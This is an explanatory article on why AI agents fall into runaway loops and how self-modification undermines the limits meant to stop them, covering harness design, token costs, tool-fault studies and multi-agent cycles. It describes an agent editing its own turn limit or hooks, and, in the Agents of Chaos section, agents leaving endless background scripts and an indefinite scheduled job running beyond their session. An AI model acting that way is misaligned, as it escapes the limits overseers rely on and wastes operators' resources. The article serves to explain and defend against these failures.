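# Preventing runaway loops and unsafe self-modification in AI agents

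## What is an agent's control loop, and what makes it stop?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, letting the model call tools and see the results. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. The program, called the harness, carries out commands in the model's output, such as opening a file or querying a database, and adds the results to the text for the next model call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as a model plus a harness, which builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are programming agents of this kind.

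Repetition makes an agent useful because the agent can try a fix, see it fail and try another. Repetition also creates two hazards. A run may keep using money, computing time and outside services without making useful progress, which makes it a runaway even if it would eventually end. And an agent that can edit its own instructions, settings or code can make a fault permanent.

### One turn, step by step

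The repeated cycle of observing, planning, acting and reflecting is the agent's control loop, and one pass through it, with one model call, is a turn. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. On each turn the harness does the following:

1. It builds the context, meaning all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and the history of earlier turns. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes Codex also adding the current folder and a note on which folders its commands can write to.
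2. It calls the model. The reply contains text for the developer, a request for one or more tools, or both. Here the model requests a run of the test suite.
3. It runs the tools, perhaps after checking a permission rule, and collects the output. Three tests fail.
4. It appends the request and the output to the history.
5. It decides whether to continue. If the reply contained a tool request, the harness goes back to step 1. Otherwise the run is over.

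Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a session like this one to its end. In the second turn, the agent reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it writes only a sentence reporting the fix. The model retains nothing of the session between calls, so the agent has continuity only because the harness resends the history.

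The act-and-observe part of this design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a Google model, PaLM-540B, was prompted to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the resulting observation. For question answering, the model could search Wikipedia for an article, look up a phrase in it, or end the run by giving an answer. Yao and colleagues also stopped every run at 7 steps on one set of questions and 5 on another, because they found that more steps did not help. A frequent error was that the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. They counted this among "reasoning errors", which made up 47% of the failures in a sample they read by hand.

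A few months later, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added reflection, splitting the work between an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection step that writes down what went wrong. The actor receives that note on its next attempt, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts the result. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the method completed 130 of 134. A handwritten rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Recent systems still combine a ReAct actor with Reflexion's self-reflection. The one described in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three notes in memory.

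### Exits and effective bounds

The stopping rule in step 5 leaves the decision to the model. GitHub's *The agent loop* states that the model determines when to stop, while the Copilot program only executes the tools the model requests and calls the model again. Bolin describes the same rule for Codex. Anthropic offers caps on turns and spending for agents built with its software, but both default to no limit.

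This rule doesn't depend on test results. The loop continues if the model requests another tool after every test has passed, and it ends if the model announces success while two tests still fail. To guard against stopping too early, GitHub's "autopilot" mode requires the model to call a special tool to declare the task complete. If a run ends without that call, the harness inserts a message telling the model to continue, which restarts the loop. This makes abandoned tasks less likely, but the end of the run still depends on something the model writes.

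Such a condition is an exit, a point where the loop may end. An effective bound is a stronger limit that the harness enforces outside the model, that covers the whole feedback path and that is certain to end it. (A feedback path is any route by which a step's output can cause the same step to run again.) The distinction is central to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, in which Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that searches agents' source code for loops without an effective bound. One of their examples comes from an open-source project called bisheng. Its code calls a model again as long as the model's reply ends in a tool request, and it appends each web-search request to the history before the next call. The loop has an exit, because the model may stop requesting searches. It has no cap on calls and no time limit, so Hou and colleagues record the exit but don't count it as a bound.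 The code also contains a "break" statement that leaves only a small inner loop while the outer one continues, though a hurried reviewer might mistake it for a safeguard.

No method can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a checker could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the checker predicts a halt and halting if it predicts an endless loop. Either answer is wrong, so the checker cannot exist. This result, known as the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. It is still possible to prove whether particular programs halt, but this is difficult for an agent because its next step depends on generated text and on files and websites that may change while it runs. A counter makes the prediction unnecessary. The harness starts at 30, say, subtracts one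 on each turn and stops the loop at zero, whatever the model writes. Model calls and tools need their own time limits, because the counter stops falling if a command hangs. The counter also ends a run that would have succeeded on turn 31 just as it ends a hopeless one.

### When several agents share the work

Many systems divide a task among agents in a manager-worker graph, in which a manager hands out tasks and receives results. For example, the manager gives a failing test to a coder, which edits the source and returns a patch. The manager then passes the patch to a tester, which runs the test suite and reports back. A router, which is either a fixed rule or another model call, runs the coder again if a test failed or ends the loop if all passed.

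Each of the three agents has its own control loop, and the graph adds a larger loop around them, from coder to tester to manager and back to coder. Suppose the developer caps the coder and the tester at 20 turns per assignment. Each assignment then ends within 20 turns, but the manager can hand out the same job again. Over 50 rounds, the two workers could take 2,000 turns in total without either exceeding its cap. Hou and colleagues point out that, with nested calls, a turn cap on an inner agent does not generally cover an outer cycle in which an evaluator keeps sending work back.

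A limit that covers the outer cycle has to count something that every round adds to, such as handoffs or total spending. Anthropic lets developers set a spending cap that works this way. The cost of subagents (Anthropic's name for workers) counts toward the parent's total. Once that total reaches the cap, the harness starts no more subagents and stops any still running in the background.

### What retained history costs

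A long run costs more than its number of turns suggests, because the harness sends the history again on every turn. Let the starting prompt contain P tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and let each turn add T tokens of model output and tool results. The first turn processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and turn n processes P + (n − 1)T. Over N turns the starting prompt contributes N·P. The additions contribute T·(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)), which is T·N(N − 1)/2. The total is therefore

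N·P + N(N − 1)T/2

input tokens. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of attacks that run up a victim's bill, use the same formula with T as the average size of a tool result.

With P = 5,000 and T = 2,000, the model processes 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 input tokens over ten turns. Over a hundred turns, it processes 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million, which is about 74 times as much input for ten times as many turns.

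Prompt caching reduces this cost. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for the repeated part. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of writing new text to the cache as 1.25 times the normal input rate, and the price of rereading it as 0.1 times that rate on most models, or 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1. The table applies those prices to the example, excluding the charge for model output and assuming no cache misses.

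| Input for the example run | 10 turns | 100 turns | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 140,000 | 10.4 million | 74× |
| Claude Opus 5, no cache | $0.70 | $52.00 | 74× |
| Claude Opus 5, cached | $0.20 | $6.37 | 31× |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no cache | $1.40 | $104.00 | 74× |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cached | $0.32 | $5.09 | 16× |

Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model grow linearly with the length of a conversation instead of quadratically. That seems right for the new computation, but at these prices the bill still has a quadratic term, because the provider charges a little each time the model rereads the whole history. In the example, rereading on Opus 5 overtakes writing as the larger part of the total cost at turn 25.

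The savings also depend on the cache staying valid. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default, restarting the clock on each use, so an entry can expire while a slow test suite runs. Changing a tool's description invalidates the whole cache. A complete miss on turn 100 of the example would make that turn's input cost about eleven times as much as a hit would. OpenAI applies the same 1.25 times multiplier to cache writes on GPT-5.6 and later models, with a default lifetime of 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, the discount for cached input varies by model family and is larger on newer models.

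The other remedy is to shorten the history. Claude Code and Codex both do this automatically when the context grows too long, replacing older material with a summary or a shorter list of items. If compression keeps the context below some size C, then N turns process at most N·C tokens, plus those used for summarizing, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and compressing history on models from two providers. Keeping the raw history raised the average cost of a session by 21.2 to 35.9%. On twelve tasks that needed earlier results, agents with compressed history succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 with the other, compared with 2 times each when the harness deleted the history. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that deletion is a poor way to save money.

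Compression affects stopping in two ways. First, it removes an accidental limit. The example's context passes 200,000 tokens on turn 99, so a model with a 200,000-token maximum could not continue without compression. With compression, the loop can go on indefinitely. Second, Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary. An instruction to give up after three attempts could disappear if it appears only in the opening request.

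### What an agent may be able to change about itself

Appending results to the history changes what the model does on its next turn, but the effect normally ends with the session. Self-modification means a lasting change that an agent makes to itself, and there are several layers at which it can happen:

- **Memory** holds notes for later attempts. Reflexion works at this layer. Shinn and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and usually keep between one and three notes.
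- **Instructions** are the standing text in the context. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md and includes it in every request, so a sentence added there survives compression.
- **Settings** determine such things as which tools run without approval and how many turns a run may take.
- **Tools** are the programs the model can call. An agent that writes code may be able to write itself a new tool or alter an old one.
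- **Code** here means the harness itself, including the loop, the router and any counter.
- **Weights** are the numbers that training sets inside the model. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 successful records that ReAct prompting had produced. People ran that training, but an agent with access to a training system could in principle start something similar on its own records.

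The boundaries are not sharp. For example, van Duijn and colleagues treat fine-tuning as one kind of memory. The order still matters in practice, because a person can read a bad note and delete it, while a bad change to the weights is much harder to find and may require restoring an earlier copy of the model.

Unsafe self-modification can lead to runaway loops because the limits on a loop are in the agent's settings and code layers. A turn limit of 30 is certain to end a loop only while the number stays at 30 and the code that checks it keeps running. If the agent can edit the files that contain both, the limit also depends on model output. Even without hostile intent, a coding agent whose task keeps failing with a "turn limit reached" error might raise the limit as it would fix any other configuration problem, and the new value would then apply to every later run.

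Where a limit is stored therefore matters as much as its value. In a sample program from Anthropic, the developer's code sets a cap of 30 turns, while the agent's instructions and hooks (small programs that can check or block a tool call) come from the project folder where the agent edits files. Unless the harness or the operating system prevents writes to those files, the agent could edit a hook in that folder, so the hook gives weaker protection than the cap. To be effective, a limit has to be part of a protected core, meaning the files and processes that set an agent's limits and judge its work, and that the agent cannot write to.

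## Why does a single agent keep going without making progress?

An agent gets stuck when something keeps prompting the model to make another tool call. The trigger is usually a result that looks like unfinished work, such as an error message, an empty field or a reviewer's complaint. The model also adds to the problem because once its text starts repeating, it becomes more likely to keep repeating.

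### An empty value, turn by turn

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent when order 4417 will arrive. The agent has a lookup tool that takes an order number and returns a delivery date. The order exists, but the warehouse hasn't set a date yet, so the tool returns an empty value.

| Turn | Request | Result | Why another try looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4417 | empty | The number may need a prefix |
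| 2 | ORD-4417 | empty | It may need leading zeros |
| 3 | 004417 | empty | The database may have been down for a moment |
| 4 | 4417 | empty | The lookup may also need the customer's name |
| 5 | 4417, Smith | empty | There may be a separate field for the name |

All five requests look up the same record because this tool ignores prefixes, leading zeros and names, but the agent can't see that. An empty value could mean a missing order, a badly formatted number, a brief outage or a date that nobody has set, and turns 2 to 5 give the agent almost no help in telling these apart.

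Carrying on isn't irrational here. Suppose the agent initially thinks a format problem and a missing date are equally likely, and can think of ten formats, exactly one of which would work if the format were the problem. After four formats have failed, the probability of a format problem has dropped only from 50% to 37.5% (0.3 out of a remaining 0.8). The next format still has a 1 in 16 chance of working, which may seem worth trying if a call costs a fraction of a cent.

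If the tool had reported on turn 1 that the order existed but had no delivery date yet, the agent could have told the customer on turn 2. That reply would have contained no tool request, so the harness would have stopped. An error code alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agent would still have had to guess whether another attempt could succeed. A repetition check might have ended the run sooner, but the customer would still have had no answer.

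### When a tool stays broken

Permanent and temporary faults can produce the same error message, but retrying only helps with temporary ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to such faults. The agents used outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers placed a program between the agents and the tools that could alter single characters in a few words, replace about a third of the words, return the wrong type of data, return an error, delay the answer by 30 seconds, or never answer.

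Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects on GitHub. Permanent faults made up about 91% of the mix, and permanent error messages alone made up about 66%. Bug reports over-represent lasting faults, so they treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary conditions.

The experiment compared three harnesses: OpenAI's Agents SDK, the widely used open-source framework LangChain, and a plan-and-execute loop from a benchmark called MCP-Bench, in which the model writes a new list of tool calls every round. Each ran with two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks repeated three times, for a total of 450 runs with faults and 450 matched runs without. With faults, the average task score, assigned by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Only 7 to 19%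 of runs were unaffected, depending on the harness and model. Since 12% of all the runs meant to have faults never encountered one, actual recovery was probably even rarer.

The table shows what the agent did next after a failed call, and in how many runs it called the same failing tool at least three times in a row.

| Harness | Tried another tool | Tried the same tool | Stopped calling tools | Runs with 3+ tries in a row (of 150) |
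|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 68% | 21% | 11% | 25 |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% | 7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% | 6 |

About 8% of the runs contained a retry loop. The longest had 12 consecutive retries. In another run of the same task, the agent made 52 tool calls and used 107,849 tokens.

In this experiment, trying another tool could rarely have helped, although it looks more sensible than retrying. Once a permanent fault was active, it affected every later call to any tool. The best response was usually to stop and report the problem. One agent did so, telling the user that a map search was unavailable and offering a different approach, but the judge gave it zero on every measure. Training a model on scores like that would teach it to keep trying.

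In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never determined whether a fault was permanent. It typically treated the fault as a wrong parameter and changed the parameter slightly. On a fortune-telling task it did this for four planning rounds in a row, much as the shop's agent did with its order number. On a task about car prices, after all three tools had denied access, the model wrote that it "could stop" and then tried again.

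The larger model handled faults no better than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6%, and its retry loops were slightly longer (4.5 consecutive retries on average, against 3.9). Both models kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest advantage for either. When the larger model finished, its answers scored somewhat higher (3.68 against 3.26). The study also provides little evidence about temporary faults, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. An agent that learned to give up at the first error would therefore have done well in this study but might do badly elsewhere.

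Each failed call also increases token use, because the harness resends the error with the rest of the history. In *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) tested Cline, an open-source coding agent. In these tests, which they completed in May 2025, error loops rapidly exceeded the models' context limits.

### Parsers, checkers and lost records

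An agent can also get stuck when its own replies are malformed. Many harnesses require the model's plan in a strict format such as JSON and can't use a reply with a missing bracket. The MCP-Bench loop responds to a malformed plan by asking the model to fix the format. This works for a small mistake, but not when, for example, the reply hit a length limit, because a second reply of the same length will be cut off in the same place. An error message such as "reply cut off at 4,000 tokens" would lead the model to write a shorter plan, whereas "Invalid JSON" leads it to look for a punctuation error.

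Reviewers can cause the same trouble. Reflexion, for example, repeats until its evaluator accepts the result. This is fine when the evaluator runs a test suite that the code can pass, but much less safe when the evaluator is a model told to find weaknesses in a report, because almost any report has some. If each round has an independent probability q of acceptance, the cycle takes 1/q rounds on average, which is 5 at 20% and 50 at 2%. At zero, it never ends. An acceptance rule such as "no factual errors and all four questions answered" gives the reviewer a way to approve the work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent with an optional self-critique phase in each turn before the agent acts. The critique doesn't repeat within the turn, though it can still prompt the model to request more work.

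Sometimes an agent keeps checking an answer it already has. In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to use tools and asked it "What's 2+2?" The calculator returned 4, but the model went on to calculate 4 − 2 and then 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. They traced this to their own setup, which inserted tool results without the marker that closes the model's private reasoning, so the model had no signal that it was time to answer. Runs averaged 4.2 turns when 3.2 would have been enough.

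They report the same figures for another change, which forced the model to write at least 150 tokens at every step. They had introduced that minimum because 42% of training runs were ending before the model called any tool. Applying it only to the first step cut that share to 13%, but applying it to every step led to needless tool calls, so a rule against stopping too early can easily keep an agent from stopping when it should.

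Compressing the history can also cause an agent to repeat old work. OpenDev shortens older observations when the context is nearly full, and the MCP-Bench loop has a model summarize the buffer that holds earlier results and error messages. Suppose the summary of the shop's run reads "looking up the delivery date for order 4417" and omits the formats that failed. The agent may then start again with the prefix. To prevent this, the summary needs to list what the agent tried and how each attempt ended. This risk follows from how these systems work, but there seems to be no published count of how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of kept, deleted and compressed histories didn't measure repeated attempts.

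Finally, some tasks are impossible for the agent to complete. The car-price agent could not get its data from any tool it had. A coding agent may face two tests that contradict each other, so fixing one breaks the other. The second case is harder to notice because each turn changes the code and produces a different error, which looks like progress. If the harness accepts only a declaration of success, an agent that correctly concludes the task is impossible has no honest way to finish. The harness also needs to let the agent stop and report what blocked it.

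### Repetition inside the model

A language model can also get stuck within a single reply, before it uses any tool. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially prone to this. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 replies per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls randomness; at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. They counted a reply as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

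Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its replies, compared with 37% for the 32-billion version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Looping was also more common on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% at the easiest third.

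Pipis and colleagues explain this as a failure to learn the right next step. Suppose that in the training text a useful step follows with probability 1 − p, and a safe one, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. If the student can't tell the useful step from n plausible candidates, training spreads the probability across them. Each candidate gets (1 − p)/n, while the restatement keeps p. The restatement is then the likeliest choice whenever

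p > (1 − p)/n, or equivalently n > (1 − p)/p.

If a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to restating a fact and splits the rest equally among the candidate next steps, three candidates are enough to make restating the most likely option. With five, each candidate gets only 0.14. A model that always takes the most likely option restates the fact, ends up in much the same position and restates it again.

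To test this, they trained a small model from scratch to find paths through a graph with a five-way junction, using p = 0.3. At temperature zero, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in about 5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Higher temperatures broke up the loops but didn't make up for what the model had failed to learn. In a version that allowed wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 still needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

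They also found a kind of loop in which the model does move forward. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again, several times. In a graph task where all five branches at a junction were equally good guesses, the trained model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits.

Once a loop is under way, it strengthens itself. The model's probabilities look fairly normal at the start and become more certain with each repetition. In the graph task, including one looping example per thousand in the training data was enough to push the chance of another reset toward 100% as a loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed about the same. (Taehyun Kim later pointed out an error in how the researchers had trained the graph models. They retrained the affected models, and the main conclusions held.)

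In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open models and six commercial services on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They ran each service with its thinking mode on and off. Loop rates ranged from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking to 62% for a 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. The same Qwen model looped on only 6.7% of AIME math problems, so the benchmark rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Most of the models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

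The researchers distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat whole sentences. Numerical loops appeared in every type of model. Statement loops stayed below 3% in open models without reasoning training and reached 45% in those with it. They often began when the model couldn't find a solution and kept starting sentences with words like "But" and "Wait." The model first restated the same ideas in new wording and only later repeated itself word for word. In the model the researchers examined most closely, attention went mainly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent part. As the recent part filled with repetition, the model gave it even more weight, which made further repetition more likely.

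Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures for two model families suggest a partial explanation.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
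| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Statement loops are less common in larger models in both families, but in Qwen3 a rise in numerical loops cancels that improvement. Larger models may therefore be better at getting past an impasse in an argument without being any better at handling long strings of digits. Six models are too few to settle this, but the two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest.

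Neither study tested agents. A turn limit would not stop these loops, because each loop happens within a single turn. Only a cap on the reply's length or time would end it. The same tendency could plausibly act across turns, because the harness puts each repeated tool request back into the context, but how strong it is there is unknown.

### Weak models or poorly specified harnesses?

Most of the evidence suggests that the model causes loops within a reply. In the clearest example, Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it got stuck. QwQ-32B continued from the same text and made substantial progress. This test used only one contest problem, however, and the wider comparison between the two models is stronger evidence.

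For loops across tool calls, the harness looks more important, although the evidence is weaker. In the calculator case, a missing marker caused the extra calls. In the fault experiment, a model six times larger was not measurably more resilient. The three harnesses did differ. Under faults, the MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more than LangChain, but that difference was barely significant, and Iannillo and colleagues call it suggestive. The MCP-Bench loop also made over three times as many calls per run, so it encountered more faults.

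In all three harnesses, agents retried the same tool after 18 to 24% of failed calls. This similarity suggests that the tendency to retry comes largely from the model, while the harness controls how many chances the model has to retry. The car-price run is also evidence that the harness is not the only cause, because the model had already determined that it could stop.

Better information would probably help both strong and weak models, since no model can infer from an empty field that a warehouse hasn't set a date. But none of these studies kept the model and harness fixed and changed only the error message, from a generic failure to one that identifies the fault as permanent. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would show how many retries come from missing information and how many would happen even with it.

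## How do groups of agents fall into cycles?

Work can keep circulating among a group of agents even when each agent finishes its own control loop on time. This cycle may not be visible in the source code because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a handoff can transfer control to another agent, and a workflow transition can start a step, without any direct call in the program. The cycle is easier to see in a diagram with an arrow for each transfer.

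### Work that comes back

Suppose the shop with the missing delivery date splits its support agent in two, one for refunds and one for deliveries. The customer who placed order 4417 gets tired of waiting and asks for a refund.

```
refunds  ---- "need a delivery status" ---->  delivery
refunds  <--- "customer wants a refund" ----  delivery
```

The refunds agent's instructions require a delivery status before any refund, so it hands the case to the delivery agent. The delivery agent finds no date and sees a request for money, which its own instructions require it to hand back. The refunds agent still has no status, so it hands the case over again. Someone who read only one agent's half of the record would find nothing wrong. The fault is in how the two sets of instructions combine, because neither agent has the authority to decide on a refund when no delivery date exists.

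*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents with specialized roles in company workflows, describes two common delegation failures. In one, an agent never makes a handoff that its instructions call for. In the other, it makes the handoff but leaves out information the receiver needs. An incomplete handoff could plausibly start a cycle like the shop's, since the receiver would sensibly return the case. Simply forbidding agents to return a case to its sender would block some necessary handoffs, leaving those tasks unfinished, and would still allow a cycle through three agents.

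A manager can create a cycle even when its worker does everything right.

```
manager  ---- "fix the login tests" ---->  coder
manager  <---- "no changes needed" ------  coder
```

Say the coder fixed the tests an hour ago, but the manager's compressed history lists the job without its result. The job looks open and the coder is idle, so the manager assigns it again. The coder runs the tests, they pass, and it reports that there is nothing to change. A manager that expects a patch may treat this as a failed attempt and assign the job once more in firmer words. The harness could supply the missing fact by keeping its own list of finished jobs and adding it to the manager's context on every turn.

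With a writer and a critic, the trouble comes from the standard they work to.

```
writer  ------ draft ------>  critic
writer  <--- complaint -----  critic
```

A writer and a critic can fall into a cycle when the critic's instructions ask for reports that are short and complete but don't give a word limit or list what to cover. For example, the first draft has 700 words, and the critic asks for cuts. The second has 450 words but omits two of the five objections the first one covered, and the critic asks for them. The third draft is nearly the same as the first. Each complaint is accurate and the text changes every time, so the exchange looks like progress. Extra rounds don't help, because no draft can satisfy both complaints. A rule that accepted any draft with all five objections and at most 700 words would have let the first one through.

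Sending work back for revision is often worthwhile, though. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried several changes to ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. Their changes included clearer role descriptions and a cyclic workflow with a limit on the number of iterations. They report a 15.6% improvement for ChatDev from these changes, but add that simple fixes are still not enough to make such systems reliable.

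### Workers that start workers

Delegation can also grow out of control without any task returning to an earlier agent. If workers are allowed to start other workers, a diagram of the roles shows only one arrow from the worker role to itself, but when the system runs, the workers form a branching tree.

```
manager  ---->  worker  ---->  worker  ---->  worker  ----> ...
```

Let every agent start up to b workers, and let the tree go d levels deep below the manager. Level 1 has b workers, level 2 has b², and so on, so the total is

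b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 4, this gives:

| Levels | New workers at this level | Total workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 64 | 84 |
| 4 | 256 | 340 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,364 |

No single agent in this tree does anything extravagant. Each has a task that looks too big, a tool for getting help and a limit of four helpers, and it cannot see the other 1,363 workers. If each worker did a ten-turn run like the earlier example, which cost $0.70 without caching, 20 workers would cost $14 and 1,364 would cost about $955. Three quarters of the workers are on the last level, so limiting depth saves a lot of money. Allowing fewer helpers also saves money, since two per agent over five levels make only 62 workers. A budget shared by all the workers would stop the tree whatever its shape.

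In the worst kind of delegation chain, no agent divides the task or does any of it. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing an agent's context, warns that an agent may pass its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, and that the subagent may then do the same. Each agent can justify this because its instructions recommend delegating large tasks, and the task is as large as it was for the previous agent.

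*LCM*'s remedy is to make a subagent state, before it starts another, which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will still do itself. The rule doesn't apply to the first agent, to read-only agents that can't start others, or to an agent that splits its work into independent parallel tasks. The evaluation found no runaway delegation, which *LCM* takes as confirmation that the rule works without a fixed depth limit. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model writes both statements and could claim to keep some trivial piece of work. The exemption for parallel tasks also appears to allow the tree in the table, if each of four parallel workers may split its own share four ways. A depth limit adds little overhead, so it is worth keeping as well.

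### Conversations with no last message

In a group chat, several agents read the same transcript, and a router picks who writes next.

```
transcript  ---->  planner, coder or tester  ---->  transcript
```

A chat between agents may end when one of them writes an agreed closing phrase, or when the chat reaches a maximum number of messages. Without a maximum, the models must end the chat themselves, but they tend to answer whatever message they receive. For example, a planner writes that the plan is finished, a coder thanks it and suggests a small improvement, and a tester welcomes the suggestion and asks a question about it. Each reply is polite and relevant. Cemri and colleagues reproduce a record containing a simpler loop between two agents, built around the word "Continue." Hou and colleagues note that AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, offers termination conditions.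 Developers can still leave these out or set them too loosely to stop a loop.

If each of four agents answers every message from the others, one message draws three replies, those draw nine, and the fifth round alone adds 243. A router that picks one speaker at a time at least keeps the number of messages growing linearly.

An agent can even keep a conversation going by itself, if the harness delivers the agent's own posts to it as new messages.

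```
agent  ------ post ------->  channel
agent  <-- "new message" --  channel
```

The model can recognize its own earlier posts only by how the harness labels them. If the label is unclear, a post looks like a message from someone else working on the same things, and the model is likely to reply. The harness can prevent this by discarding incoming posts from the agent's own account.

### Four attempts to make two agents loop

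In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed this confusion in a live system. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model lasting memory, scheduled jobs and access to messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine and talked to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. The looping tests involved two agents, Ash and Flux, both using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

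A false alarm prompted the tests. Ash's group of agents had been answering each other until an owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop, with someone other than the owner making the requests.

1. The first request was to check for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes at growing intervals, declared the files stable and stopped.
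2. Next, Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file, so that each check would change the thing it was checking. Ash started two background scripts, one to monitor and one to update, and reported that the setup was complete. Both were endless loops. Asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that would scale better.
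3. In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux took its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code in the channel for comparison. Ash described the mistake precisely but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion without help and ended the conversation.
4. Finally, both agents received an instruction to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Along the way, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

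The exchange averaged fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, and its total was less than half the input of the ten-turn coding run costed earlier. At that example's price of $5 per million input tokens, 60,000 tokens would cost 30 cents. The bill would be higher if the figure leaves out the history that the harness resends on each turn. The duration is still more worrying than the amount, because an exchange that costs a few cents a day is unlikely to set off a spending alarm.

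The background scripts may matter more than the relay. Ash's own run ended properly in the second attempt, so a cap on turns would not have stopped the loops, which were now running in the operating system and using no tokens. To catch them, the harness would have to track the processes an agent starts and end them with the run, or give them their own time limits.

Shapira and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents loop. Each attempt is a single case, with the same two agents and one underlying model. The longest exchange followed an explicit instruction to keep replying. It shows that neither agent set a stopping point when the request didn't include one, but it doesn't show that agents start such exchanges unprompted. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs also failed often during the study, so the agents may have had fewer chances to act alone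 than they would in a working installation.

### How often does it happen?

Cemri and colleagues provide the largest set of evidence on frequency. The latest version of their paper, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces (complete records of runs) from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, AutoGen's successor AG2, and Magentic-One. To build their list of failures, human experts first read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks, noted problems as they found them, and then grouped the notes. These traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

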